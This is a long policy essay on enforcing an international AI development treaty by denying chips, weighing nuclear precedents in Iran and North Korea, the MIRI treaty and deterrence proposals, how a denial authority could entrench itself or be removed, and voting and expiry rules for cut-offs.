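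Outsiders had little to withhold from North Korea's nuclear program, because the country mined its own uranium and made plutonium in its own reactor. The Security Council did not restrict most of North Korea's trade until 2016, after the fourth nuclear test. By then sanctions could make the country poorer but could not take away its bombs. Force was also a poor option, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul even before the country had nuclear weapons. A state that can train a dangerous AI system on chips it already has would be in a similar position, since new restrictions would come too late to stop it.

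Iran offers evidence for both sides. Under a 2015 deal, it shipped out about 98% of its enriched uranium, admitted inspectors and got relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and from 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. By 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports an estimate by Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

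In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and although it later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, it kept them out of the bombed ones. The return of UN sanctions that September did not change this. In November 2026 Grossi reported that his inspectors still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before the strikes, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The bombing may have destroyed much of the programme, but it also deprived the outside world of its best source of information about the rest.

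The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. After talks failed in April, the United States blockaded Iranian ports in response to Iran's effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz. It suspended the blockade for about a month, then resumed it in July and imposed new sanctions on an Iranian shipping and oil-trading network the same day (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Intensifies Sanctions on Iranian Shipping Network as Naval Blockade Resumes*). By late November, American forces had turned back 158 ships and disabled six, according to *U.S. strikes vessel attempting blockade run near Iran* (Gramer).

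The blockade has done a great deal of damage. The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’* reports that consumer prices rose 85.8% in a year and the exchange rate reached a record three million rials to the dollar. In September, three senior Iranian sources admitted that the pressure was becoming harder to withstand, according to MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Stalemate Worsens As US, Iran Refuse to Back Down* (2026). Iran still had not accepted the American terms by early December. The blockade is mostly punishment, because it takes away oil revenue rather than anything Iran needs to enrich uranium.

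Iran's leaders now face a choice much like the one in the numerical example. Some officials say they will break the blockade by force. In an AFP report carried by The Times of Israel, Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, says the leaders have no consensus, because fighting might work but might also make them lose control of the economy and of security at home. He expects them to wait until January, when the Democrats take over Congress and could stop funding the war. If he is right, a weakening state will hold back while it has reasonable hope that the pressure will end.

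Uranium is easier to hide than a large AI project. Iran's most enriched uranium would fit in a few trucks and needs no electricity, whereas 20,000 AI chips and their servers weigh hundreds of tonnes and draw about 20 megawatts. After a bombing, a large AI project would probably still be easier to find than Iran's uranium, but that advantage disappears if a few hundred surviving chips are enough for a violation.

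### What the AI proposals would do next

Neither MIRI nor Hendrycks and his co-authors expect denial to be enough. Under the MIRI treaty, a member that suspects a violation first complains to the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaining state can then ask the council for help. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

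Under the treaty, any member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence could take necessary and proportionate Protective Actions by itself, without waiting for the council. It should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it could skip these steps in an emergency. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s could complete four prohibited training runs in the five days allowed for an explanation. Almost any serious violation could therefore count as an emergency, and the gradual steps might seldom apply when they were most needed.

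Scher and colleagues include several safeguards against misuse. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, may not seize territory or overthrow a government, and must stop once the threat is gone. The council reviews the attack afterwards, though the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against its own airstrike. Members also promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a state outside the treaty has made no such promise and might well retaliate.

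They argue that the treaty should be explicit about force because the threat is central to its effectiveness. They also suggest less violent ways to discourage withdrawal, such as keeping important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the chips if their owner withdrew from the treaty. This is sensible for a new data centre, but a state already thinking of leaving would be unlikely to agree to it.

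The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that a state might rush an AI project if it believed it could finish before others stopped it. Other members with their own chips might then abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted they could stop the project. A cut-off that only slows the defector could therefore fail because other members give up on it too soon, even if it would eventually have worked.

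Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote his proposal with a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company. They rely on force more directly, arguing that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." Their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished, and because every state knows this, none would try. Rivals would start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power systems, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

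Hendrycks and colleagues think that the major powers are already in this situation without having signed anything. Their proposal uses denial mainly to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small pariah states. That choice of targets makes sense, since small importers are the easiest states to cut off.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the threat works only if states can see and sabotage one another's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is fairly favourable to deterrence because it would slow all sides, but warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would remain as a credible threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

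Hendrycks and colleagues reply that protecting a data centre from missiles is impractical. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. This argument is strong for a project in one enormous building, but weaker for one spread across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. An attacker would have to find most of those sites, and bombing 20 places in another country looks much more like the start of a war than bombing one.

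### The case for stopping at denial

Force also tends to delay a project rather than end it. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with Iran again eight months later, still trying to stop its nuclear programme. A state that lost its data centres in an airstrike would still have its researchers and probably copies of its models, and could rebuild if it were able to buy more chips. An attacker would therefore still need denial to make the damage last, and denial can sometimes work without an attack.

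If a cut-off stretches a project from two months to nineteen, the other states gain seventeen months to negotiate, improve their defences or wait for a change of government in the defecting state. The defector also has to pay more for smuggled chips and less efficient factories. Some governments will pay anything for superintelligence, but others may decide that such a slow, expensive project is no longer worth pursuing.

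Denial is also easier to reverse than an attack. The defector still has its chips, nobody has died, and suppliers can resume deliveries within weeks. This makes it easier for a government to give in without humiliation. Iran observed limits on its nuclear program after 2015, which shows that a state can accept restrictions in return for sanctions relief. But such a bargain is fragile, and Iran began to break the limits about a year after the United States withdrew the relief.

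Supplying chips in instalments would make the promise of relief more believable. An authority could fill the invented state's order for 180,000 chips by releasing 15,000 each month, once inspectors had confirmed that the training run was still stopped. The state wouldn't have to trust a promise about the distant future, and the authority would risk only one month's delivery at a time. In the numerical example, a deal that reliably gave the state 45 would be better for it than a war worth 40. But after a year of good behaviour, the state would have 200,000 chips for its next attempt.

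Denial can therefore sometimes replace force against a state that still needs a lot of foreign chips, but it only postpones the decision about using force if the state can finish its project with what it already has. If pressure and an offer to let the state return to the agreement both fail, the authority's members must either use force or accept the result. The authority may not know whether the state needs more chips until it has counted the ones the state has.

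### Whose force stands behind an embargo

An authority with no troops of its own can still depend on force. To enforce a ban on chip exports, customs officers have to open crates and police have to arrest smugglers. If a company keeps training a forbidden model, its own government may have to send officers to disconnect the data centre. Most people would call this ordinary law enforcement, not war, but it works only because its targets cannot easily resist.

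International embargoes have often needed navies to enforce them. In 1966 the UN Security Council, which has no fleet, authorised Britain to stop oil tankers bound for the Mozambican port of Beira, where a pipeline led to the rebel colony of Rhodesia. The Royal Navy patrolled the area for almost ten years and kept the port closed to this oil, but Rhodesia got its supplies by other routes, largely through South Africa, which refused to take part in the embargo.

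Warships would be even less useful against chip smuggling. The 180,000 chips that the invented state wants would weigh about 3,000 tonnes in standard eight-chip servers, which a large cargo plane could carry in roughly 25 loads. A naval blockade would miss these flights, and forcing down cargo planes would be much more dangerous than checking crates before they left. The authority would therefore depend mainly on police and customs officers in the countries that make and resell chips. It would need armed forces mostly to protect its members from retaliation, including Taiwan if the factories are there.

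Inspections can also contribute to military attacks by other states. The IAEA has no army, but its member states have twice taken military action against Iran after findings by the agency. Iran's ambassador told the agency's board in November that his country would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while others demanded detailed information about its sites, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. The board had already voted 23 to 3 in September to report Iran to the Security Council, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely because Russia and China oppose it. Iran has its own reasons to keep inspectors out, but any government could reasonably worry about giving a list of its most important buildings to states that might bomb them.

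The MIRI treaty would make this worry worse. Scher and colleagues would require its technical body to give everything it learns, including inspection results, to the United States and China, the two members most able to carry out Protective Actions, so that both can check compliance for themselves. An authority could instead tell them only whether a site had passed inspection and keep the site's exact location and layout secret. The two governments would probably object, because they would have to trust the inspectors' judgement. Both would also go on collecting the same information with satellites and spies.

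## Whether the holder of the chokepoints could be removed

Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China would have the inspection results and the largest say in who gets chipmaking equipment. Other members might come to regret giving any authority both. They could quickly vote to dismiss that authority, but the vote may achieve nothing if it can cut off supplies to the states that voted for dismissal.

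### How an authority could entrench itself

Suppose a denial authority controls the supply of chips to its ten members. Three members accuse it of favouritism and call for its dismissal. The authority opens a review of their compliance and holds back their deliveries until the review is finished. Delaying doubtful shipments is part of its job, so it has broken no rule, and the other seven members have seen that criticising it can interrupt a member's supply.

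The threat of a cutoff becomes stronger as members depend more on AI. A country that lost its chip supply today would lose some research and convenience. If AI systems later run its payments, schedule its hospitals and balance its power grid, its government will be much more hesitant to vote against the supplier.

An authority can also use its power for purposes that have nothing to do with AI. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court because of the court's investigations of American and Israeli conduct. Nicolas Guillou, one of the judges, later said he had lost his accounts with American companies and most of his ability to use bank cards, although he is French and works in the Netherlands. The US government had developed these sanctions mainly for use against terrorists, criminals and hostile governments, but they worked just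 as well against people whose job was to hold officials to account.

Sastry and colleagues list similar dangers in centralising control over compute. Powerful companies could capture the regulator, and governments could suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities. Sharing control doesn't necessarily remove these dangers. If several parties can each veto large training runs, no single party can start one recklessly, but each gains enormous power over what the others may do. Nobody has yet run an authority of this kind, so these warnings are based on the general history of centralised power.

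In the worst case, the authority would turn its control of chips into armed force. It would need some computing of its own, for example to track chips and test inspection methods. Suppose it starts with 1 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and then keeps all new production, 5 million a year, claiming that nobody else can be trusted with it. If every owner loses a fifth of its chips each year, the authority will have more than half of the world's stock after three years. With capable AI models and enough drones, it could then watch its opponents, attack their computers and police their streets with very few human soldiers who might refuse an order, and it would hardly need to deny anyone supplies. Members would have plenty of warning, however, because the authority couldn't hide deliveries of 5 million chips a year.

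### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

Supporters of chip controls often point out that the world has controlled uranium for decades without creating a tyranny. Critics, including some who favour limited export controls, reply that uranium is a poor comparison. In large quantities it has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow the fuel to the reactor, and nobody has to watch what people do with the electricity.

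AI chips are general-purpose. The same rack can train a prohibited model, forecast the weather or answer a patient's questions, and an inspector can't tell which without learning something about the owner's work. The critics know of no technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. They expect strict controls to give great power to whoever runs them, because the controls are intrusive and the chips are so important. The danger is greater at a time when democracy is weakening, and they think a permanent authoritarian society could be worse than no future at all.

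Sastry and colleagues, who make the comparison with uranium themselves, accept part of this objection. They agree that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses, and note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like the uranium inside it. They therefore propose controlling only very large amounts of compute. In 2024 they estimated that renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million, far more than any consumer, university laboratory or start-up could afford. They also hope that future hardware could let a regulator check whether a computation had followed the rules without revealing anything else about it.

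The objection is therefore much stronger against some proposals than others. At $3 per chip-hour, a run at the MIRI treaty's limit would cost about $2 million, which many start-ups could afford. The treaty's monitoring would also start at 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to deal with universities, hospitals and small companies as well as a few giant data centres.

### Would a race be worse?

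Scher and colleagues think a race is more likely than their treaty to end in tyranny, because the few people in control of a superintelligence would face very little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to build institutions that could handle such a system. They also argue that many of the treaty's powers are familiar, since the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

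The strength of this reply depends partly on how long the halt lasts, and MIRI wants to be able to continue it for decades. A race might produce a winner within a few years, whereas someone could capture the treaty's machinery in any year it exists. If the chance of capture is 1% a year, it adds up to about 10% over ten years and 33% over forty. If the chance that a race ends in permanent tyranny is 25%, ten years under the treaty would be safer than the race and forty years would be more dangerous, leaving aside extinction, which is MIRI's main concern.

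All these percentages are invented, and the comparison assumes that a captured authority stays captured. If members could remove it within a year or two, even a long halt would look much safer than the race. MIRI's argument therefore depends heavily on members being able to end the treaty.

### What could bring an authority down

A denial authority would control very little directly. The factories and toolmakers are on the territory of governments with their own police and courts. Without troops, the authority could not stop Taiwan's government from ordering TSMC to ignore it, or the Dutch government from taking over important decisions at ASML, as the Dutch government did at Nexperia. States that the authority mistreats can also build substitutes, as China is doing, though this takes years.

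Like a defector, the authority needs every stage of the supply chain to keep working. If lithography, memory and packaging each have an independent 20% chance of refusing to serve an authority that has turned bad, the chance that at least one refuses is 49%. However, stopping the authority's supply is much easier than replacing it. If the Dutch refused to service lithography machines, they would hurt every innocent buyer of chips, and they would still be unable to make an AI processor by themselves. Their refusal would also not affect chips the authority already owned or permits it was refusing to sign.

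Officials and engineers could also refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days, although he had soldiers on his side. But Berlin's officials could still obey the lawful government, which had fled the city. Staff of a denial authority who refused its orders would be defying the lawful body, at least until its members formally dismissed it. An authority that used AI systems to track shipments and issue permits would also have fewer staff who could refuse.

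### A condition for removal

Much of this disagreement is about time. A simple condition makes it easier to see who could remove an authority. It is an original simplification and not an established result:

Removal is feasible if the removers can live on their existing chips for longer than they need to restore supply without the authority.

Suppose a group of states needs 60% of its present chips to run essential services, such as hospitals and payments. If it loses a fifth of its chips each year, it will fall to that level after about 2.3 years. Restoring supply might take six months if all the main supplier states are on its side, because the factories already exist. It might take four years if the memory makers stay loyal to the authority and the group has to build its own memory industry, or ten if it has to build the whole supply chain.

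| Removers | How long their chips last | Time to restore supply | Is removal feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the main supplier states and their customers | 2.3 years | 6 months | Yes |
| The same group without the memory makers | 2.3 years | 4 years | No |
| Importing states alone | 2.3 years | 10 years | No |
| All the main suppliers and customers, with 90% of chips essential | 5.7 months | 6 months | No, by about ten days |
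| All the main suppliers and customers, with monthly permits for every chip | 1 month at most | 6 months | No |

An economy that comes to rely on 90% of its chips loses most of its ability to withstand a cutoff, even though it has as many chips as before. Better algorithms could make up for lost chips, as they would for a defector, although a ban on AI research could reduce this benefit.

Smaller stockpiles, fewer independent suppliers and shorter permits make denying supplies a more effective way to enforce the agreement, but they also make it harder for members to survive a dispute with the authority.

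An authority could be strong enough to stop any single importing state from defecting and still be removable, because a defector usually acts alone, while the main supplier states could act together against the authority. Hardware locks are more likely than the other methods to prevent removal, since even united suppliers might not be able to replace locked chips before the chips' permits ran out.

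The condition covers what states are able to do, but not whether they would be afraid to do it. Five supplier governments might know that together they could restore supply within six months. Each could still wait for the others, because the first to object might be cut off alone. The authority would encourage this caution if it offered generous supplies to any government that stayed loyal.

### SWIFT and dollar sanctions

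Governments have already used other shared systems to coerce others. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how this happens without anyone planning it. Businesses converge on a central hub because sharing one is cheaper. A government with legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions can then collect information from it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

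One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Its founders only wanted to make payments more efficient. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records. SWIFT refused, saying it was only a carrier, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data to track terrorists, and SWIFT gave in. In 2012 the European Union, partly under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks to isolate the country.

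In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it continued to serve Iran. The European Union wanted to keep Iran connected, but SWIFT, which is based in Belgium and subject to European law, disconnected important Iranian banks and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The episode weakens the argument that governments can always take back control of a chokepoint on their own soil. A company that needs American customers, technology or money may obey Washington even when its own government tells it not to.

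Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to support trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Russia and China have had more success with their own payment systems, which they started in 2014 and 2015. After the European Union disconnected several large Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022, Russia kept trading, increasingly in roubles and yuan. But in 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments because they feared American sanctions.

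Russia has partly escaped American financial power, but it can't stop the United States from using that power against anyone else. That power seems to be declining very slowly. The dollar's share of the world's official currency reserves fell from about 71% in 1999 to about 57% in 2025, or roughly half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would still be around 50% in the late 2030s. Reserves are only a rough guide to control over payments, but the trend suggests that American control is unlikely to weaken much within a few years.

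Farrell and Newman think hubs last a long time but can change. States stay in a network only while leaving would be worse for them. The greatest threat to American power is that its allies will decide to leave, because they control important hubs or could build their own. This fits the removal condition, in which suppliers' cooperation can shorten the wait from ten years to six months.

Programmers could write a rival to the SWIFT messaging system fairly quickly, but it would be almost useless until many banks joined. A working EUV machine is extraordinarily difficult to build, but it would be valuable to a country even if nobody else had one. A determined state can therefore escape a chip chokepoint on its own, given enough time.

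The United States has given up one such chokepoint voluntarily. Until 2016 a contract gave it an implicit veto over ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet domain names. Other governments had pressed for change for years, and Edward Snowden's disclosure of American surveillance in 2013 made the veto harder to defend. Farrell and Newman describe the veto as mainly a backstop against other governments taking control, so Washington gave up little that it was using. Members of an AI agreement could not count on an authority to give up its power as willingly if it used that power every week.

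### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an authority far stronger than one that only withholds supplies. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, license the others and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch also wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse.

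Members would have found the Authority very hard to dismiss. Seizing one of its plants or wilfully interfering with its work would have been an international crime, and no government could have used a veto to escape punishment. A state that shut out the Authority's inspectors because it thought them corrupt would have been in much the same legal position as a state that wanted a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the American study on which Baruch based his plan. An AI treaty that treated every obstruction of its enforcers as a violation would entrench them in the same way.

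The location of the plants would have made the Authority easier to remove. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world to maintain a strategic balance. If one country seized the installations on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and installations of their own. Baruch estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The host countries could therefore have broken up the Authority, but probably only by starting a nuclear arms race.

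Chip factories don't offer the same balance as nuclear plants. A country that seized a plant full of bomb material would have most of what it needed for a bomb, but one that seized a memory factory would have only memory chips. This makes it harder for a single country to defect successfully, but also harder for any country to survive on its own without the authority.

The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates had privately criticised the ban on vetoes as "unrealistic" from the start. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account that favours the Soviet side, says that majority voting would have given control to the United States. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's vote that December gives this complaint some support. Ten members approved a report containing the plan's main principles, none opposed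 it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. A government that expects to be outnumbered in every vote can't rely on voting to remove anyone. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to trust the Authority before the United States disarmed.

The Soviet Union might have refused even if the plan had offered a better way to dismiss the Authority. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Their scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949. Still, the plan gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse by placing the Authority beyond Soviet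 control. China could raise much the same objection to an AI authority run by America's allies.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to an authority that its members had no way to control, even if it never abused its position. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that person uses it. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it, and the slave still has good reason to flatter him and watch his moods.

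A government that depends on an authority's permits could behave in the same way. It might drop an awkward inquiry into the authority's spending, or vote for the authority's preferred candidate, even though nobody had threatened it. Anyone counting the authority's unjustified cut-offs would find none. Pettit does not regard interference as domination when the people subject to it share control over the rules that bind them. An authority that had to follow rules its members could contest and change would therefore not dominate them, even if it refused the same shipments as an authority that did.

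Critics such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter think that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so the members of an authority that will almost certainly never abuse its power lose very little freedom. This reply is reasonable for a body that lasts two years under people everyone knows, but less reassuring for one that may last for decades, since nobody can say who will eventually run it.

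Thomas Simpson raises a more awkward objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). A group strong enough to restrain a ruler is strong enough to dominate other people. If five supplier states can remove a denial authority, they can also agree to refuse chips to a poor country that makes none, whether or not the authority still exists. Because the five would have to agree, they might be less likely to abuse their power than a single ruler, which gives that country some protection. But the power to remove the authority mainly protects the five, and a country with nothing to withhold would still depend on their goodwill unless it had a real say in their decisions.

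## Rules that keep the power to deny limited and reversible

If a country has nothing to withhold, only the denial authority's rules can protect it from that authority. Rules won't restrain suppliers who all want to break them, but they do determine what happens when suppliers disagree or do nothing. These rules are hard to draft because most that protect an innocent member also give a guilty one more time.

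### Who finds a violation and who acts on it

The nuclear system divides inspection, judgment and punishment among three bodies. IAEA inspectors report what they saw and where a state kept them out. The agency's board of 35 governments decides whether this amounts to non-compliance. It can then report the state to the UN Security Council, which can oblige every country to apply sanctions. This protects an accused state, because a government seeking sanctions has to persuade inspectors it doesn't control, and then other governments on both the board and the Security Council.

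The IAEA's process for referring violations to the UN Security Council is slow. Its board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, but the first sanctions came only that December. A party breaking an AI agreement could finish a 290-day training run in those fifteen months. North Korea had even longer, since the board reported it in 1993 and the Council imposed no sanctions until after its 2006 nuclear test.

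Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions on itself or an ally. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would still have treaty members report suspected dangerous AI projects to the Council, where the United States and China could block any action against themselves.

The MIRI treaty would be faster, but it separates the roles much less. A suspected state would have to open a site within 24 hours of the council's demand, up to 20 times a year. Both council members must consent to the demand, so either could refuse an inspection of its own data centres. *Article III* of an earlier version of the treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, would let a simple majority of a 15-member council approve inspections, so no country could block an inspection of its own sites by itself.

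Drafters also have to decide what to do when inspectors can't tell whether a state has broken the rules. This will happen often, because small undeclared sites are hard to find and, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the vast majority of verification methods still need years of research. If doubt is never grounds for a cut-off, a state that breaks the rules can avoid one by keeping inspectors out, but if doubt is always enough, the authority can cut off any state by demanding to see something no government would show.

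A reasonable compromise is to let the authority stop deliveries of new chips when a state refuses an inspection, since a pause of a few weeks does little harm to an innocent state. The authority should need positive evidence of a violation before it closes cloud accounts or stops renewing permits for chips already in use.

### The snapback rule for Iran

The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, but with a rule that could bring them back. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that any participant in the deal could start a 30-day process by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted.

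Russia could normally protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions in the UN Security Council. But under the snapback rule in the 2015 nuclear deal, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution.

Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. On September 19, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the relief. Under the rule, the sanctions returned on September 27, 30 days after the process began, even though two permanent members opposed their return.

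Carrying out the decision has gone much worse. Russia and China say the sanctions ended for good on October 18, 2025, when the Council's resolution was due to expire. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair and can't work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Diplomats say the two countries also rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in September 2026, Russia and China opposed reviving the committee, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven Council members voted for it.

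The sanctions therefore returned without UN monitoring. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* suggests that Western governments could set up their own monitoring team, as they did after Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept the findings of even a competent team. An AI treaty with a snapback rule should also keep inspectors and committee chairs in office until members agree on successors, so that nobody can disable the authority by blocking appointments.

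The rules should also specify who can start the process. In 2020 the United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback rule after leaving the deal, and most of the UN Security Council refused to recognise the attempt. In 2026 Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the rule through their own violations.

The rule has a serious defect as a model for an authority that members should be able to restrain, because one government could have restored the sanctions alone. Britain, for example, could have made the complaint and then vetoed continued sanctions relief. It would be safer to start the countdown only after inspectors report a violation, and to let a fixed number of governments stop it.

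The deadline also has to be short enough to enforce the limit. Thirty days is short enough for a 290-day training run, but 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI treaty's limit tenfold in that time.

### How many governments must agree

Suppose five governments each hold a key and vote on every proposed cut-off. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a justified cut-off and a 20% chance of supporting an abusive one. If they decide independently, the chance that exactly three support a justified cut-off is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 20%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three governments from five. The chance is 41% for exactly four and 33% for all five. Under a rule that requires at least three keys, 94% of justified cut-offs would therefore pass.

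The last two columns of the table instead cover the case where three of the five always vote the same way, perhaps because two of them depend on the third for their defence.

| Keys required | Justified cut-offs approved, all independent | Abusive cut-offs approved, all independent | Justified, with a bloc of three | Abusive, with a bloc of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 5.8% | 80% | 20% |
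| 4 | 74% | 0.7% | 77% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 51% | 0.8% |

If governments decide independently, requiring four of the five keys instead of three prevents about a fifth of the justified cut-offs and almost nine-tenths of the abusive ones. Requiring all five makes abuse extremely rare, but a real violator would escape a cut-off two times in three.

The bloc removes much of this protection. If three keys are enough, its leader alone decides, and the bloc raises the chance of abuse from 5.8% to 20%. If four keys are required, the bloc raises that chance more than tenfold. If the key-holders were the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and the other four always followed Washington, the figures would be 80% and 20% however many keys the treaty required.

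A bloc can also protect a defector. If one key-holder always sides with the defector, a rule requiring three keys still allows 82% of justified cut-offs, but a rule requiring four allows only 41%, and a rule requiring five allows none. The drafter should therefore spread the keys among governments with different allies and interests, including some that only import chips, before deciding how many keys to require.

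An authority can also try again after losing a vote. If it proposed an abusive cut-off every month and the votes were independent, it would have a 51% chance of succeeding within a year under the three-key rule and about an 8% chance under the four-key rule. The treaty could prevent repeated attempts by requiring new evidence for a second vote.

Requiring three keys to hold back new chips seems reasonable, since a mistake interrupts deliveries for a few weeks. Four would be better for stopping chips that are already running, because hospitals and payment systems may depend on them.

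### What happens if nobody acts

Supply can continue until the authority stops it, or lapse unless the authority renews it. In theory, the two defaults can have identical odds. If a chip needs signatures from two of five governments to renew its permit, it stops only if four refuse to sign. The odds are then the same 74% and 0.7% as under a rule that lets supply continue until four governments vote to end it.

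The choice of default matters when governments fail to vote. Suppose each key-holder has a 10% chance of missing a vote because of an election, a cyberattack or a domestic political dispute. If supply continues by default, the chance of stopping a real violator falls from 74% to 57%, and the chance of abuse against an innocent party falls to 0.4%. If permits lapse by default, those chances are 78% and 2.4%.

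Permits that lapse unless renewed become much more dangerous if renewal needs many signatures. If four of five signatures are required, two missing ones would stop an innocent member's chips, and the chance of this is 8% every month. Anyone who wanted to shut down a rival's data centres would only have to keep two governments from answering.

The published plans have different defaults. Under Belfield's agreement, a state gets no state-of-the-art chips until the international agency has certified its regulations, and the state must keep complying after that. The MIRI treaty presumes approval for chip sales within its member states. Belfield's default is stricter on newcomers and would be easier to abuse, since the agency could keep chips from a state by delaying its certificate.

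Snapback combines the two defaults, and something similar could work for chips. Supply would normally continue, but once inspectors formally reported a violation, it would stop after a few days unless three of the five key-holders voted to continue it. A single ally could no longer protect a violator by delaying the decision, and the authority couldn't cut off an innocent member by failing to act.

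### Cut-offs and powers that expire

A cut-off without an end date can continue after the reasons for it are gone. The UN embargo on Iraq could end only with a new Security Council resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. In 2000, the Council imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea for twelve months. The two countries made peace, and the embargo lapsed in 2001 without anyone having to agree to lift it.

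However, expiry dates weaken enforcement. Suppose a cut-off lasts 90 days and needs four keys to start and four to renew. If every vote is independent, a justified cut-off has only a 30% chance of starting and then lasting a year. Requiring only three keys to renew raises this to 62%. The real chances should be higher, because governments that supported a cut-off once would probably do so again.

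Each renewal is also a chance to bargain. Most of the European Union's economic sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless all member states renew them, and Hungary has used these votes to win concessions. To avoid this risk with Russia's central bank reserves, the Union voted by majority in December 2025 to freeze them indefinitely.

Requiring a power to be renewed provides little protection if its holder can renew it alone. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. Such an emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, but every president did, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. An AI authority's powers should therefore expire unless its members vote to renew them, perhaps every five years, and its staff should have no vote.

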